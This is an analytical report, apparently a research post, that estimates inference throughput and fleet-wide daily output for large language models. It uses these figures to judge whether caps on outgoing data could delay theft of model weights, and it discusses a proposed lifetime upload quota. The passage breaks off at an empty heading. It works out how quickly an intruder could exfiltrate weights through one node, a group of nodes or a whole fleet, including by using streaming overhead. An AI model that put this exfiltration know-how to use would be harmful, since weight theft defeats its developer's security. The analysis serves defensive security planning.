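N is the number of simultaneous requests, and s is the number of tokens per second each one receives. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints DeepSeek's overview of its service for 27–28 February 2025. The nodes generating answers averaged about 14,800 output tokens per second each, and s was 20 to 22. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an N of about 700 per node.

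The two factors work against each other. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM*, a guide to reproducing the company's own speed records, has results for both extremes:

| Node | Simultaneous requests | Tokens/s per request | Output tokens/s for the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 chips | 1 | 275 | 274 |
| 8 B200 chips | 3,072 | 11.7 | 35,612 |
| 8 H200 chips | 1 | 158 | 158 |
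| 8 H200 chips | 1,024 | 11.3 | 11,489 |

When the B200 node handled 3,072 requests at once instead of one, it produced 130 times as much text per second, but each customer received text at about 1/24 of the speed.

### Why larger batches produce more text

In each decode step, a node adds one token to every answer in the batch, the group of requests it is handling together. The chips read the weights from memory once for the whole batch. They also read each request's KV cache, the stored results of earlier calculations on the prompt and the answer so far. Each request has a different cache, so the amount of cache data the chips read grows with the number of requests.

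If reading from memory were the only thing that took time, a decode step would last

t = (M + N × L × c) / B

where M is the bytes of weights the chips read per step, L is the average length of a customer's context in tokens, c is the bytes of stored context per token, and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. Each request gets one token per step, so s is 1/t and

R = N × B / (M + N × L × c)

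With few requests, M is much the larger term in the brackets, so doubling N almost doubles R. With very many requests, the stored context is the larger term, so the step time grows almost in proportion to N and R levels off towards B / (L × c).

The eight-chip H200 node in NVIDIA's test, for example, has a total memory bandwidth of 38.4 TB per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 store 576 numbers per token in each of their 61 layers, so at two bytes per number, c is about 70 KB per token. NVIDIA's test used prompts of about 1,000 tokens and answers of about 2,000, so the average context during decode was about 2,000 tokens, which takes up 144 MB per request.

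M depends on the batch size because these models are mixtures of experts. A single request uses only 37 billion parameters per token, or 37 GB at 8 bits. But if the router picked all 256 experts in a layer equally often, eight per token, 128 requests would together use 98 per cent of them in every step. M is therefore close to the full 671 GB for large batches.

| Simultaneous requests | Bytes read per step | Tokens/s per request, at most | Output tokens/s for the node, at most |
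|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 GB | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| 128 | 689 GB | 56 | 7,100 |
| 1,024 | 818 GB | 47 | 48,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,103 GB | 35 | 104,000 |

Increasing the batch eightfold, from 128 to 1,024 requests, multiplies the ceiling by 6.7. Nearly tripling the batch from there, to 3,000, only doubles the ceiling. The batch cannot grow much further, because the weights and 3,000 stored contexts almost fill the node's 1,128 GB of memory.

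### How close real nodes come to the ceiling

With 1,024 requests, NVIDIA measured 11,489 tokens per second on this node, about a quarter of the 48,000 that memory bandwidth would allow. The formula leaves out arithmetic, data exchange between chips and the processing of new prompts. For a single request, the measured speed was about 15 per cent of the bandwidth limit. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortfall in such cases to the thousands of small programs that a chip has to start and synchronize for each token.

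The formula can give too low a ceiling when the node uses speculative decoding, in which the system guesses one or more tokens ahead and the model checks the guesses in a single step. One reading of memory can then yield more than one token. If the system guesses one token ahead and is right 70 per cent of the time, each step yields 1.7 tokens on average, and the ceiling rises by the same factor.

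For DeepSeek's production service, the average context was 4,989 tokens. An H800 chip reads about 3.35 TB per second from memory, or 26.8 TB per second for eight. Even if the time spent on the weights were zero, R could not exceed

26.8 TB / (4,989 × 70,272 bytes) = about 76,000 tokens per second

without speculative decoding. DeepSeek achieved 14,800, or 19 per cent of that.

Longer contexts lower the ceiling sharply. In AgentX, a SemiAnalysis test that replays real sessions with programming assistants, the median input is 140,000 tokens. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 KB per token, one such context takes 9.8 GB. The H200 node would have room for about 46 of them next to the weights, and its ceiling would drop from 104,000 to under 2,000 tokens per second. Newer models often store less per token, but longer contexts lower their ceilings too. Wccftech, a technology news site, reports a peak of 226 tokens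 per second per chip for a GB300 rack running DeepSeek with very long contexts. On short questions, the same type of rack produces thousands of tokens per second per chip.

### Measured rates for eight-chip nodes

DeepSeek's 14,800 tokens per second is the most useful of the published figures because it comes from a live service with paying and non-paying customers. It is an average for nodes in decode. (Averaged over all the nodes in use that day, including those in prefill, output was about 8,600 tokens per second per node.)

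DeepSeek reached this rate by spreading each copy of the model over 18 decode nodes, or 144 chips. Each chip then holds only two of the selectable experts per layer, plus one that runs for every token. This leaves more memory for customers' contexts and allows larger batches. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) makes the general point that output per node rises as more nodes share the experts.

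An intruder trying to steal the weights from one of these nodes would find only 16 of the 288 experts in each layer (256 distinct experts and 32 duplicates). They would have to fetch the rest over the internal network before sending them out.

About two months later, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, tried to match DeepSeek on a cluster of 96 H100 chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,282 output tokens per second per node, with prompts of 2,000 tokens. Each chip handled 256 requests, or 2,048 per node, so each customer got about 11 tokens per second, half the speed DeepSeek's customers got. The first token took two to five seconds. In a second test, with contexts of 4,000 tokens and simulated speculative decoding, each node produced 17,373 tokens per second.

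The SGLang developers also ran the model on the same chips in a more conventional arrangement, with each copy split over two nodes. Their new arrangement was 5.2 times faster. An operator who upgrades its software may therefore need a much higher cap even if it buys no new chips.

The slowest result comes from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs DeepSeek-R1 on H20 chips. According to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), each eight-chip node produced 5,700 output tokens per second with inputs of 4,096 tokens. An H20 can do about 15 per cent as many 8-bit operations per second as an H800, yet each node produced 39 per cent as many tokens per second as DeepSeek's. The H20's memory is slightly faster than the H800's, so although the workloads differ, the result fits the view that decode speed depends heavily on memory speed.

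NVIDIA announced in 2025 that one system with eight of its Blackwell chips could produce over 30,000 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1. Its guide lists 35,612 output tokens per second, which confirms this. Such a rate would be rare in practice, since it requires serving 3,072 customers at once, each receiving fewer than 12 tokens per second.

### The copy time for one node

DeepSeek's production average is the reference case for one node:

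- 14,800 tokens per second × 4 bytes = 59,200 bytes per second, or about 59 KB per second
- 59,200 × 86,400 seconds = 5.1 GB per day
- 671 GB / 5.1 GB per day = about 131 days

If a cap allowed exactly this much plain text, an intruder using all of it would need more than four months to send out one copy of the weights.

Without a cap, the node's network connection would barely slow the intruder down. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* gives the network speed of B200 servers as 400 Gbit/s per chip, or 50 GB per second. One port at that speed could carry the 671 GB in about 13 seconds, and is about 845,000 times faster than the node's text output requires. These ports connect machines within a data centre, and a line to the outside may be slower, but even an ordinary 1 Gbit/s line would need only an hour and a half. Because normal network equipment is so much faster than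 the text output requires, somebody has to impose the cap deliberately.

The 131-day figure is also based on counting only plain text. If the same node streams each token as a separate event of about 360 bytes, it sends out 5.3 MB per second, and the copy time falls to 35 hours.

### Benchmarks that count the prompt

Only output tokens count toward the cap, but some benchmarks include prompt tokens in their totals. In NVIDIA's H200 test, output was 11,489 tokens per second, but "total token throughput" was 17,234 because it included the prompts, which were half as long as the answers.

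The difference is much larger in InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' continuously updated benchmark. One of its standard workloads has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* lists 1,779 tokens per second per chip when each customer receives 50 per second. It converts this rate into a price per million "total tokens", so the rate includes input. Only one token in nine is output, so each chip sends out about 198 tokens per second and an eight-chip node about 1,580, or 6.3 KB. The copy time is therefore 3.4 years, compared with 136 days if the published rate were treated as output alone.

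The InferenceX comparison of GB200 and B200 systems from 22 May 2026 used 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Its price formula again uses the rate as total tokens, and R = N × s confirms this reading. In the largest test, 32 chips handled 16,130 requests at 17.8 tokens per second each, so they produced at most about 287,000 output tokens per second, or 9,000 per chip. The published rate of 14,659 per chip must therefore include input. Half of it, about 7,330, is output.

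MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, probably counts only output tokens. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists MLPerf results without specifying whether they include prompt tokens. In a separate test, the cloud company CoreWeave reports 441,740 tokens per second on 68 chips of a GB200 rack and explicitly calls them output tokens. That is 6,496 per chip, close to the 7,261 per chip in the MLPerf table for the same type of rack. Including the prompts would probably not change the total much, because the test questions are short problems in mathematics, science and programming, while MLCommons allows answers of up to 20,000 tokens.

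### Racks of 72 chips

A rack of 72 chips can serve as one unit because its internal connections are fast. In NVIDIA's GB200 rack, each chip exchanges data with the others at 900 GB per second, 18 times faster than the network between B200 servers. In the MLPerf round of September 2026, four GB300 racks together produced 2.7 million tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1, or about 676,000 per rack. NVIDIA's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, produced 1.18 million in a preview entry.

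The table applies the reference-case calculation to the measured systems. All copy times are for 671 GB of weights at 4 bytes per token.

| System and test | Date | Output tokens/s | KB/s | GB/day | Copy time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H20, Ant Group | Sept 2025 | 5,700 | 23 | 2.0 | 341 days |
| 8 H200, NVIDIA guide | 2025 | 11,489 | 46 | 4.0 | 169 days |
| 8 H800, DeepSeek in production | Feb 2025 | 14,800 | 59 | 5.1 | 131 days |
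| 8 H100, SGLang | May 2025 | 22,282 | 89 | 7.7 | 87 days |
| 8 B200, NVIDIA guide | 2025 | 35,612 | 142 | 12.3 | 55 days |
| 8 B200, MLPerf | Sept 2026 | 58,913 | 236 | 20.4 | 33 days |
| GB300 rack, InferenceX, 8,000 in and 1,000 out | 2026 | about 99,000 | 395 | 34 | 20 days |
| GB200 rack, InferenceX, 1,000 in and 1,000 out | May 2026 | about 528,000 | 2,111 | 182 | 3.7 days |
| GB300 rack, MLPerf | Sept 2026 | 676,283 | 2,705 | 234 | 2.9 days |
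| Vera Rubin rack, MLPerf preview | Sept 2026 | 1,183,327 | 4,733 | 409 | 1.6 days |

The first GB300 figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs MI300X*, which lists 12,350 total tokens per second per chip at 95 tokens per second per customer. It is approximate because SemiAnalysis calculates some figures per decode chip or per prefill chip when different chips handle the two phases.

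The MLPerf rates in the table come from the "offline" test, in which the system has all the questions from the start and no customer is waiting. They are best read as the most a rack can produce on short questions, so a cap based on them would probably be higher than a live service needs.

Some of the copy times for Blackwell chips are too long because those systems ran a 4-bit version of the model. NVIDIA's guide recommends that version for the B200, and the GB200 rack in the InferenceX test also used it. The 4-bit version takes up about 336 GB plus scale factors, so an intruder would need about 27 days instead of 55 to copy it from the B200 node in the guide, and less than two days to copy it from the GB200 rack.

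Packaging uses far more bandwidth at these rates. At 360 bytes per token, a Vera Rubin rack would need 426 MB per second for its streamed answers, which would be enough bandwidth to send out the weights in 26 minutes.

### How fast each customer is served

The same rack can have a copy time of days or years, depending on how fast its operator wants each answer to be. These are five results from the InferenceX test of May 2026 on GB200 chips, converted to output tokens and scaled up to 72 chips:

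| Tokens/s per customer | Requests per chip | Output tokens/s for the rack | Copy time for 671 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 | 0.1 | 2,200 | 888 days |
| 164 | 5 | 41,000 | 47 days |
| 91 | 51 | 277,000 | 7.0 days |
| 43 | 179 | 456,000 | 4.3 days |
| 18 | 504 | 528,000 | 3.7 days |

The last two rows show R levelling off on real hardware. Requests per chip rise 2.8 times, while output rises by only 16 per cent.

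Several companies now sell "fast modes" at higher prices, which move their nodes towards the top of this table. SemiAnalysis describes an extreme case, TileRT, which is software that handles one request at a time on an eight-chip node. In its test with GLM-5 on B200 chips, TileRT reached 494 tokens per second, which is very fast for one customer but means the node sends out only 2 KB per second. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5 takes up about 744 GB, so copying it out at that rate would take almost 12 years. Z.ai and Xiaomi already use TileRT for fast versions of their models. An operator could give such nodes a far lower cap than the rest if it enforced the two limits separately.

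### Faster hardware and larger models

At a fixed number of bytes per token, copy time is proportional to W/R. If a node's output doubles and the operator raises the cap to match, the copy time halves unless the weights also double in size.

R has been rising quickly. In the MLPerf round of September 2025, GB300 racks produced 5,842 tokens per second per chip on DeepSeek-R1, according to NVIDIA. A year later, the same type of rack reached 9,393, which shortens the copy time from 4.6 to 2.9 days. The increase came mainly from better software. On a version of the test that limits how long customers wait, NVIDIA reports that output rose by a factor of up to 2.7 in six months.

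New hardware raises throughput further. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises that Vera Rubin has up to 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 rack, but that figure appears to come from a test with product images. On DeepSeek-R1, Vera Rubin's throughput was 1.75 times that of the GB300 rack in the offline test and 2.5 times in a test that required about 67 tokens per second per customer.

Output per rack rose by a factor of 2.8 from the GB300 result of September 2025 to the Vera Rubin result of September 2026. To keep the copy time at 4.6 days, the weights would have had to grow from 671 GB to about 1.9 TB. Moonshot AI's weights grew by a factor of 1.6, from 959 GB for Kimi K2 in July 2025 to 1.56 TB for Kimi K3, so model growth offset only part of the gain in output.

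A larger model usually also generates text more slowly. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, 2.8 times as many as DeepSeek-R1. If a Vera Rubin rack's output fell in the same proportion, it would produce about 421,000 tokens per second, and copying out Kimi K3's weights at that rate would take about 11 days. This estimate is rough because stored context and software also affect the speed, but it is well above the 1.6 days for DeepSeek-R1.

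A smaller model is harder to defend because there is less data to copy and the rack produces more tokens per second. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion parameters, which take up about 64 GB at 4.25 bits each. In MLPerf, a GB300 rack produces 1.2 million tokens per second with this model, nearly twice as many as with DeepSeek-R1. If these are all output tokens, the copy time is under four hours, compared with 2.9 days for DeepSeek-R1 on the same type of rack. Whether the published rate includes input tokens matters more here, because MLCommons (2026) lists an average of 5,000 input tokens and 1,250 output tokens for the speed test. If it did include them, the copy time would be five times as long, or about 18 hours.

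## How much a whole fleet sends out per day

If a single DeepSeek node sent out the model's weights instead of answers, it would take about 131 days to send a full copy. The company's whole fleet would take about one day, because it sends out 131 times as much text as one node. The largest providers now handle far more text than DeepSeek did when it published its figures, but their published totals combine input and output, so any estimate of their output is very rough.

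### DeepSeek's fleet in February 2025

The DeepSeek overview that Atlas Cloud reprinted covers the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. In that time, the models V3 and R1 took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. They ran on an average of 226.75 nodes (about 1,800 chips) and a peak of 278 nodes (about 2,200 chips).

At 4 bytes per token, the output comes to:

- 168 billion tokens × 4 bytes = 672 GB per day
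- 672 GB / 86,400 seconds = 7.8 MB per second
- 671 GB / 672 GB per day = 1.0 days

The fleet therefore sent out about as many bytes of text each day as one 8-bit copy of the model contains. The two numbers are almost identical by coincidence, and only if each token is 4 bytes. At 3 bytes per token, the output would be 504 GB, or 0.75 copies, and at 5 bytes it would be 840 GB, or 1.25 copies.

A fleet's copy time is one node's copy time divided by the number of nodes that write answers, because every node holds the same weights and an intruder needs only one copy. One node in decode writes 14,800 tokens per second, or about 1.28 billion per day. At that rate, 131 nodes write 168 billion tokens per day, which is as much data as one full copy of the weights.

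The other nodes ran prefill. According to DeepSeek's *open infra index*, each prefill node handled 73,700 input tokens per second. At that rate, processing 608 billion input tokens a day takes about 95 nodes. Adding the 131 decode nodes gives 226, close to the reported average of 226.75. This match confirms that the 14,800 tokens per second apply only to decode nodes, but it is not independent evidence, because DeepSeek presumably calculated the rates per node from the same daily totals.

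If each node has its own cap, the time needed to steal the weights depends on how much of the fleet an intruder controls. It would take 131 days through one node, which holds only some of the model's experts. The smallest group with a complete copy of the model is 18 decode nodes, which together send out 92 GB per day. An intruder could send out the weights in 7.3 days by controlling such a group, or in a day by controlling the whole fleet.

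A cap has to allow for the peak as well as the average. DeepSeek moves nodes to research and training at night, so the number of nodes in use roughly follows demand. If output rose in the same proportion, it reached about 9.5 MB per second when 278 nodes were running, though short surges may have gone higher. A cap at that rate would let a full copy of the weights out in less than 20 hours.

DeepSeek gives only a combined total for V3 and R1, which are the same size. If one cap covered both models, an intruder could use the whole 672 GB to steal either one. If each model had its own cap and traffic were split equally, copying one would take two days.

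These figures are for plain text. If DeepSeek streamed every token as a separate 360-byte event and the cap applied to the packets, the same answers would take up 60 TB per day, or 90 times the size of the weights.

### Which tokens leave the network

Prompts and other input, which do not count towards the cap, made up 78 per cent of the 776 billion tokens that DeepSeek's models handled that day. More than half of the input, 342 billion tokens, did not need to be processed again because DeepSeek had stored the results for the same text on disk. This happens, for example, when a customer continues a conversation and the software resends all the earlier messages.

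Some output tokens also stay inside the fleet. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. R1's reasoning is sent to the customer along with the answer, but some providers keep the reasoning inside or send only a summary, while still billing it as output. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, and only the answer leaves, the output count is four times the number of tokens sent out.

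Whether text used by a company's own products counts as sent out depends on where the boundary of the protected network is. Suppose a search engine uses a language model to summarise web pages. If the network contains only the machines that run the model, each summary leaves it on the way to the search servers, even though it is still inside the company, and a cap on outgoing data has to allow for it. If the network also includes the search servers, the cap has to allow for only the text that reaches the person searching and everything else those servers send out.

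### An estimate from the number of users

Output can also be estimated from the number of users, without token totals. Brown and colleagues assume that a model similar to GPT-4 has 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text per day. At 500 words per page and 6 bytes per word, including the space, that is 30 KB per user and 3 TB in total. They assume that the weights take up 3.6 TB, so the service would send out text equal to 0.83 times the size of the weights per day, and the copy time would be 1.2 days.

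This is close to DeepSeek's one-day figure, but partly by chance. Brown and colleagues' service has about four and a half times DeepSeek's output, and its model is more than five times as large. If their provider served the model at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, the weights would be 0.9 TB and the daily output would equal 3.3 copies of them.

The number of users is now much higher. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), a live report from OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, cites chief executive Sam Altman as saying that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. If each of them received 30 KB every day, the total would be 36 TB per day, 12 times Brown and colleagues' figure.

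An average of 5,000 words per weekly user per day is probably too high. Many weekly users do not come back every day, and 5,000 words is nearly 17 answers of 300 words each. If each weekly user received an average of two such answers per day, that would be 3.6 KB per user and 4.3 TB in total. At 10 KB per user, the total would be 12 TB. The number of answers is a guess in each case, but even the low total is larger than the weights of any of the open models in the earlier table.

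Altman also said in June 2026, according to The American Bazaar, that 100,000 tokens a month is now "about the per capita average in the world". For 8.2 billion people, that is 820 trillion tokens per month, or 27 trillion per day. This figure cannot cover all providers, because Google alone reports about four times as many. It is fairly close to the total for OpenAI's API, so Altman may have meant only OpenAI's tokens.

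If so, 27 trillion tokens per day is about 23,000 per weekly ChatGPT user. Most of these are probably input. If between 1 and 25 per cent are output, each user receives 0.9 to 23 KB per day, which suggests that 30 KB is too high an average. Use is also very uneven. Altman added that the heaviest user at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, the same amount as a million people would use at the average rate.

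User counts also leave out most of the traffic from software that calls a model automatically. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports 180 trillion tokens per day for its Doubao models. The Doubao app has more than 200 million daily users, according to iFeng's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). Dividing the tokens among them would give up to 900,000 per user per day, far more than anyone reads or types. At 30 KB each, 200 million users would receive 6 TB per day, or 1.5 trillion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the company's total.

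These estimates cover only text. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, adding one 1.5 MB image per user per day would multiply the volume by about 50, and adding half an hour each of speech and video would raise it to more than 38,000 times the volume of text alone.

### How much of a token total is output

Providers usually announce how many tokens their models "process", which appears to mean input and output together. To estimate how much text a fleet sends out, an outsider has to guess what share of those tokens is output.

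Output made up 22 per cent of DeepSeek's input and output tokens in February 2025, and 11 per cent in the standard workload of SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI355X*. The share is probably much lower for programming assistants, which work in many small steps and resend the whole history to the model at each step.

Suppose an assistant starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 50 steps. In each step, the model writes 1,000 tokens, and the commands it runs return 2,000 tokens of results. The first request has 20,000 input tokens, the second has 23,000, and the last has 167,000. Altogether, the model reads 4.7 million tokens and writes 50,000. Output is about 1 per cent of the total, and the text that leaves the network takes up 200 KB.

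Output's share of all tokens also appears to be falling worldwide. According to a report by the consultancy Exponential View, summarised in Exame's *O paradoxo dos tokens* (2026), the total number of tokens grew 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026 while output grew 30-fold, so output's share fell by about 23 per cent. Exponential View counts hidden reasoning as a production cost and not as output, so its definition of output is close to what leaves a network.

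In all these cases, output tokens make up between 1 and 25 per cent of the total, with 5 per cent as a middle value. At 4 bytes per output token, each trillion tokens in a published total then corresponds to between 0.04 and 1 TB of outgoing text, or 0.2 TB at the middle value.

### What the providers publish

The Stack reports that OpenAI's APIs, through which other companies' software uses its models, were processing more than 15 billion tokens per minute at the end of March 2026, or more than 21.6 trillion per day. This figure covers several models and probably excludes ChatGPT, so it adds to the estimate from ChatGPT's users.

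At Google's developer conference in May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai put the company's token totals at about 19 billion per minute for its APIs and more than 3.2 quadrillion per month overall, as Spider's Web reported in *Google pokazał swoją potęgę* (2026). The overall total is about 107 trillion tokens per day. The monthly total grew 6.7-fold in a year, from 480 trillion.

By October the APIs had reached nearly 32 billion tokens per minute, or 46 trillion per day. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* that much of this comes from Google's own search engine and office software, but he gives no figures. The totals from May make his claim doubtful. The APIs then accounted for only about a quarter of the company-wide total, which appears to include internal use, so most of that use was probably outside the API figure.

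ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens per day is the largest daily total any of these companies has announced. Tan Dai, the head of its cloud business, gave the figure in June 2026 and said it had grown more than tenfold in a year. It covers all the models in the Doubao family and probably includes both ByteDance's own app and outside customers.

The only estimate for Anthropic comes from outside the company. OhmyNews' *미국 '초고가 두뇌' vs. 중국 '초저가 인프라', 승자는 누구?* (2026) starts from annual revenue of $47 billion, about 80 per cent of it from API customers. It converts the resulting API revenue of about $103 million per day into 10 to 20 trillion tokens per day, which implies a price of about $5 to $10 per million tokens. At $2 per million, the average price that Exame cites from the research organisation Epoch AI, the same revenue would pay for 51 trillion tokens per day.

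Another reason to treat the OhmyNews article with caution is its claim that more than 200 companies each use over a trillion ByteDance tokens per day, which would add up to more than ByteDance's total. The estimate for Anthropic is still useful as a rough order of magnitude, since the calculation is easy to repeat with other prices.

| Provider | Date | Tokens per day | What the total mixes | Output in TB per day |
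|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, APIs | March 2026 | 21.6 trillion | input and output, several models | 0.9–22 |
| Google, APIs | October 2026 | 46 trillion | input and output, several models, perhaps some internal use | 1.8–46 |
| Google, whole company | May 2026 | 107 trillion | input and output, several models, internal use | 4.3–107 |
| ByteDance, Doubao models | June 2026 | 180 trillion | input and output, several models, probably its own app | 7.2–180 |
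| Anthropic, outside estimate | May 2026 | 10–20 trillion | input and output, several models | 0.4–20 |

National and worldwide totals are much larger, but no single cap applies to them. China's total was more than 500 trillion tokens per day in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Exponential View puts the worldwide total at more than 30 quadrillion tokens per month, or about 1,000 trillion per day. Google's and ByteDance's own figures would together make up nearly 30 per cent of that, so they are at least compatible with it.

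### Daily output divided by the size of the weights

The sizes of closed models are as uncertain as their output, and the earlier range of 0.5 to 4 TB may be too low for the largest. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*, unconfirmed industry estimates put Anthropic's Fable 5 at about 5 trillion parameters and its Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion. Their weights would take up about 5 TB and 8 TB at 8 bits per parameter, or half that at 4 bits. A range of 0.5 to 8 TB, with a middle value of 2 TB, covers these estimates and smaller models.

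A provider's daily output divided by the size of the model's weights is the number of copies' worth of text it sends out per day. The inverse of this ratio is the copy time in days under a cap equal to the average output. For example, OpenAI's API sends out 4.3 TB of text per day if 5 per cent of its traffic is output. For a 2 TB model, the ratio is 2.2 and the copy time is 11 hours.

The full range for the same traffic is 0.1 to 43. The low end combines the smallest output with the largest model, and the high end does the opposite, so the true value is unlikely to be near either end.

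A copy time of 100 days requires a ratio of 0.01, which is below every range in the table below. The lowest value, 0.05 for Anthropic, corresponds to 20 days, and the middle values correspond to between about one hour and one day. Therefore, a cap high enough to let through all of a large provider's text in plain form cannot delay a thief for months if the cap applies to the whole service's total output and the thief can use the full allowance.

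The ratio for a single fleet or site could be lower than the provider's total suggests. The totals cover several models, and a provider that runs each model on a separate network can cap each one separately. With four equally busy models of the same size, each fleet's ratio would be a quarter of the value in the table. A provider can also divide one model's fleet among several sites. If ten equally busy sites had separate caps and an intruder got into only one, the ratio there would be a tenth of the ratio for the model's whole fleet. Neither reduction applies if the intruder can move data between the networks and send it out through all of them.

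By Exponential View's figures, the world's output rose 30-fold in 15 months, while the weights of leading models grew much less. If DeepSeek's output had grown as fast as the world's, it would have reached about 20 TB per day by April 2026. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up 0.85 to 0.90 TB, so the fleet would send out text equal in size to 22 to 24 copies of the weights per day, up from one copy in February 2025. V4 Pro is only about 30 per cent larger than V3, so nearly all of this increase comes from traffic. Google's API traffic grew by about two thirds in the five months to October 2026. At that pace, a model's weights would have to double about every seven months to keep the ratio constant, provided that output's share of the traffic did not change.

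The table uses 4 bytes per token for DeepSeek and the published totals, and 6 bytes per word for the estimates from users. The range for DeepSeek covers 3 to 5 bytes per token. The range for Brown and colleagues' model covers storage at 16 or 4 bits per parameter. The other rows use weights of 0.5 to 8 TB.

| Service and date | Output per day | Weights | Copies' worth of text per day: middle value | Range | Copy time at the middle value |
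|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, February 2025 | 0.50–0.84 TB | 0.671 TB | 1.0 | 0.75–1.25 | 1 day |
| GPT-4-like model, Brown and colleagues' assumptions | 3 TB | 0.9–3.6 TB | 0.83 (at 16 bits) | 0.83–3.3 | 1.2 days |
| ChatGPT, estimated from users, September 2026 | 4.3–36 TB | 0.5–8 TB | 6 | 0.5–72 | 4 hours |
| OpenAI, APIs, March 2026 | 0.9–22 TB | 0.5–8 TB | 2.2 | 0.1–43 | 11 hours |
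| Google, APIs, October 2026 | 1.8–46 TB | 0.5–8 TB | 4.6 | 0.2–92 | 5 hours |
| Google, whole company, May 2026 | 4.3–107 TB | 0.5–8 TB | 11 | 0.5–213 | 2.3 hours |
| ByteDance, Doubao models, June 2026 | 7.2–180 TB | 0.5–8 TB | 18 | 0.9–360 | 1.3 hours |
| Anthropic, outside estimate, May 2026 | 0.4–20 TB | 0.5–8 TB | 1.5 | 0.05–40 | 16 hours |

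## Whether a model's lifetime output can stay below its own size

Most of the large providers probably send out at least one model copy's worth of text per day, so a cap high enough to allow their traffic would delay theft of the weights only briefly. In 2024, Greenblatt proposed limiting the total amount a model sends out over its lifetime. If this quota is smaller than the smallest copy worth stealing, no intruder can get the whole model out over the network, however long they take. The plan only makes commercial sense if all the answers customers receive over the model's lifetime take up less space than the model itself.

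### The compute-optimal argument

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that the lifetime output of a developer's best model can realistically stay below the model's own size. If customers are going to run vastly more tokens through a model than it saw in training, he reasons, the developer would do better to spend more on training and sell a better model. He therefore expects at most 10 or 100 times as many tokens in inference as in training, and perhaps fewer.

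Greenblatt then applies a rule about training. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the best results come at about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio now named after their model Chinchilla. Most inference tokens are prompts, which do not leave the network, so Greenblatt concludes that a top model's output tokens and its parameters may be similar in number, or at least within a factor of 10 or 100 of each other.

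Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, because it also has to work backwards through the model to correct the weights. A developer that trains on 20 tokens per parameter and then uses the same amount of computation for inference will therefore process 20 × 3 = 60 tokens per parameter. If 5 per cent of those are output, the model produces 3 tokens per parameter over its lifetime. If the share is between 1 and 25 per cent, it produces 0.6 to 15. These figures don't depend on the model's size, because a developer that keeps to 20 tokens per parameter trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

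A model's lifetime output can take up many more bytes than its weights even when the numbers of tokens and parameters are similar. At 4 bytes per token and one byte per parameter, 3 tokens per parameter take up 12 times as much space as the weights. For the output to stay below the size of the weights, each token must take less than a third of a byte, or about 2.7 bits. The best compression results for English and code are below that, so on these assumptions a lifetime quota would work, but only if the output is compressed.

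Greenblatt gave a 25 per cent chance that thieves would have to resort to physical access, which would require the model's total output to be smaller than its weights. He gave a 60 per cent chance that upload limits would be a useful line of defence. They could still be useful if output is several times larger than the weights, because a thief would have to divert a large part of the traffic for a long time without anyone noticing.

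### The GPT-6 example

Greenblatt tested the idea on GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. He assumed that GPT-4's weights compress to 1 TB and that each generation uses 100 times as much training compute as the last. Under the Chinchilla rule, each generation then has ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text, so GPT-6 would take up 100 TB, or 10¹⁴ bytes. He imagined it writing a short, 100,000-token book for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

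Greenblatt compares the two numbers at 0.1 bits per token, which he calls optimistic. The table adds plain text and 1.5 bits per token, a rate between the earlier results for Python code and English encyclopedia articles. The last column replaces his 100 TB with 8 TB, the highest of the unconfirmed estimates for current models at 8 bits per parameter.

| Size of a token | Total output | Divided by 100 TB | Divided by 8 TB |
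|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes | 3,200 TB | 32 | 400 |
| 1.5 bits | 150 TB | 1.5 | 19 |
| 0.1 bits | 10 TB | 0.1 | 1.25 |

With 100 TB of weights, the plan works at 0.1 bits and narrowly fails at 1.5 bits. With 8 TB, it fails even at 0.1 bits. Greenblatt warned that he was ignoring algorithmic improvements, which could make GPT-6 much smaller than he assumed, and that developers might also need to protect smaller models.

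He also reached a similar total from real traffic, which suggests that the example of a book for everyone doesn't greatly exaggerate demand. Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words per day. If a tenth of them came from GPT-4, it generated about 2 trillion tokens in six months. If each generation produced ten times as many tokens as the last, GPT-6 would produce 2 × 10¹⁴, a quarter of the total in the book example. All the ratios in the table would then be a quarter as large, and the output of an 8 TB model would be smaller than the model at 0.1 bits per token but still larger at 1.5.

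### How developers divide their compute

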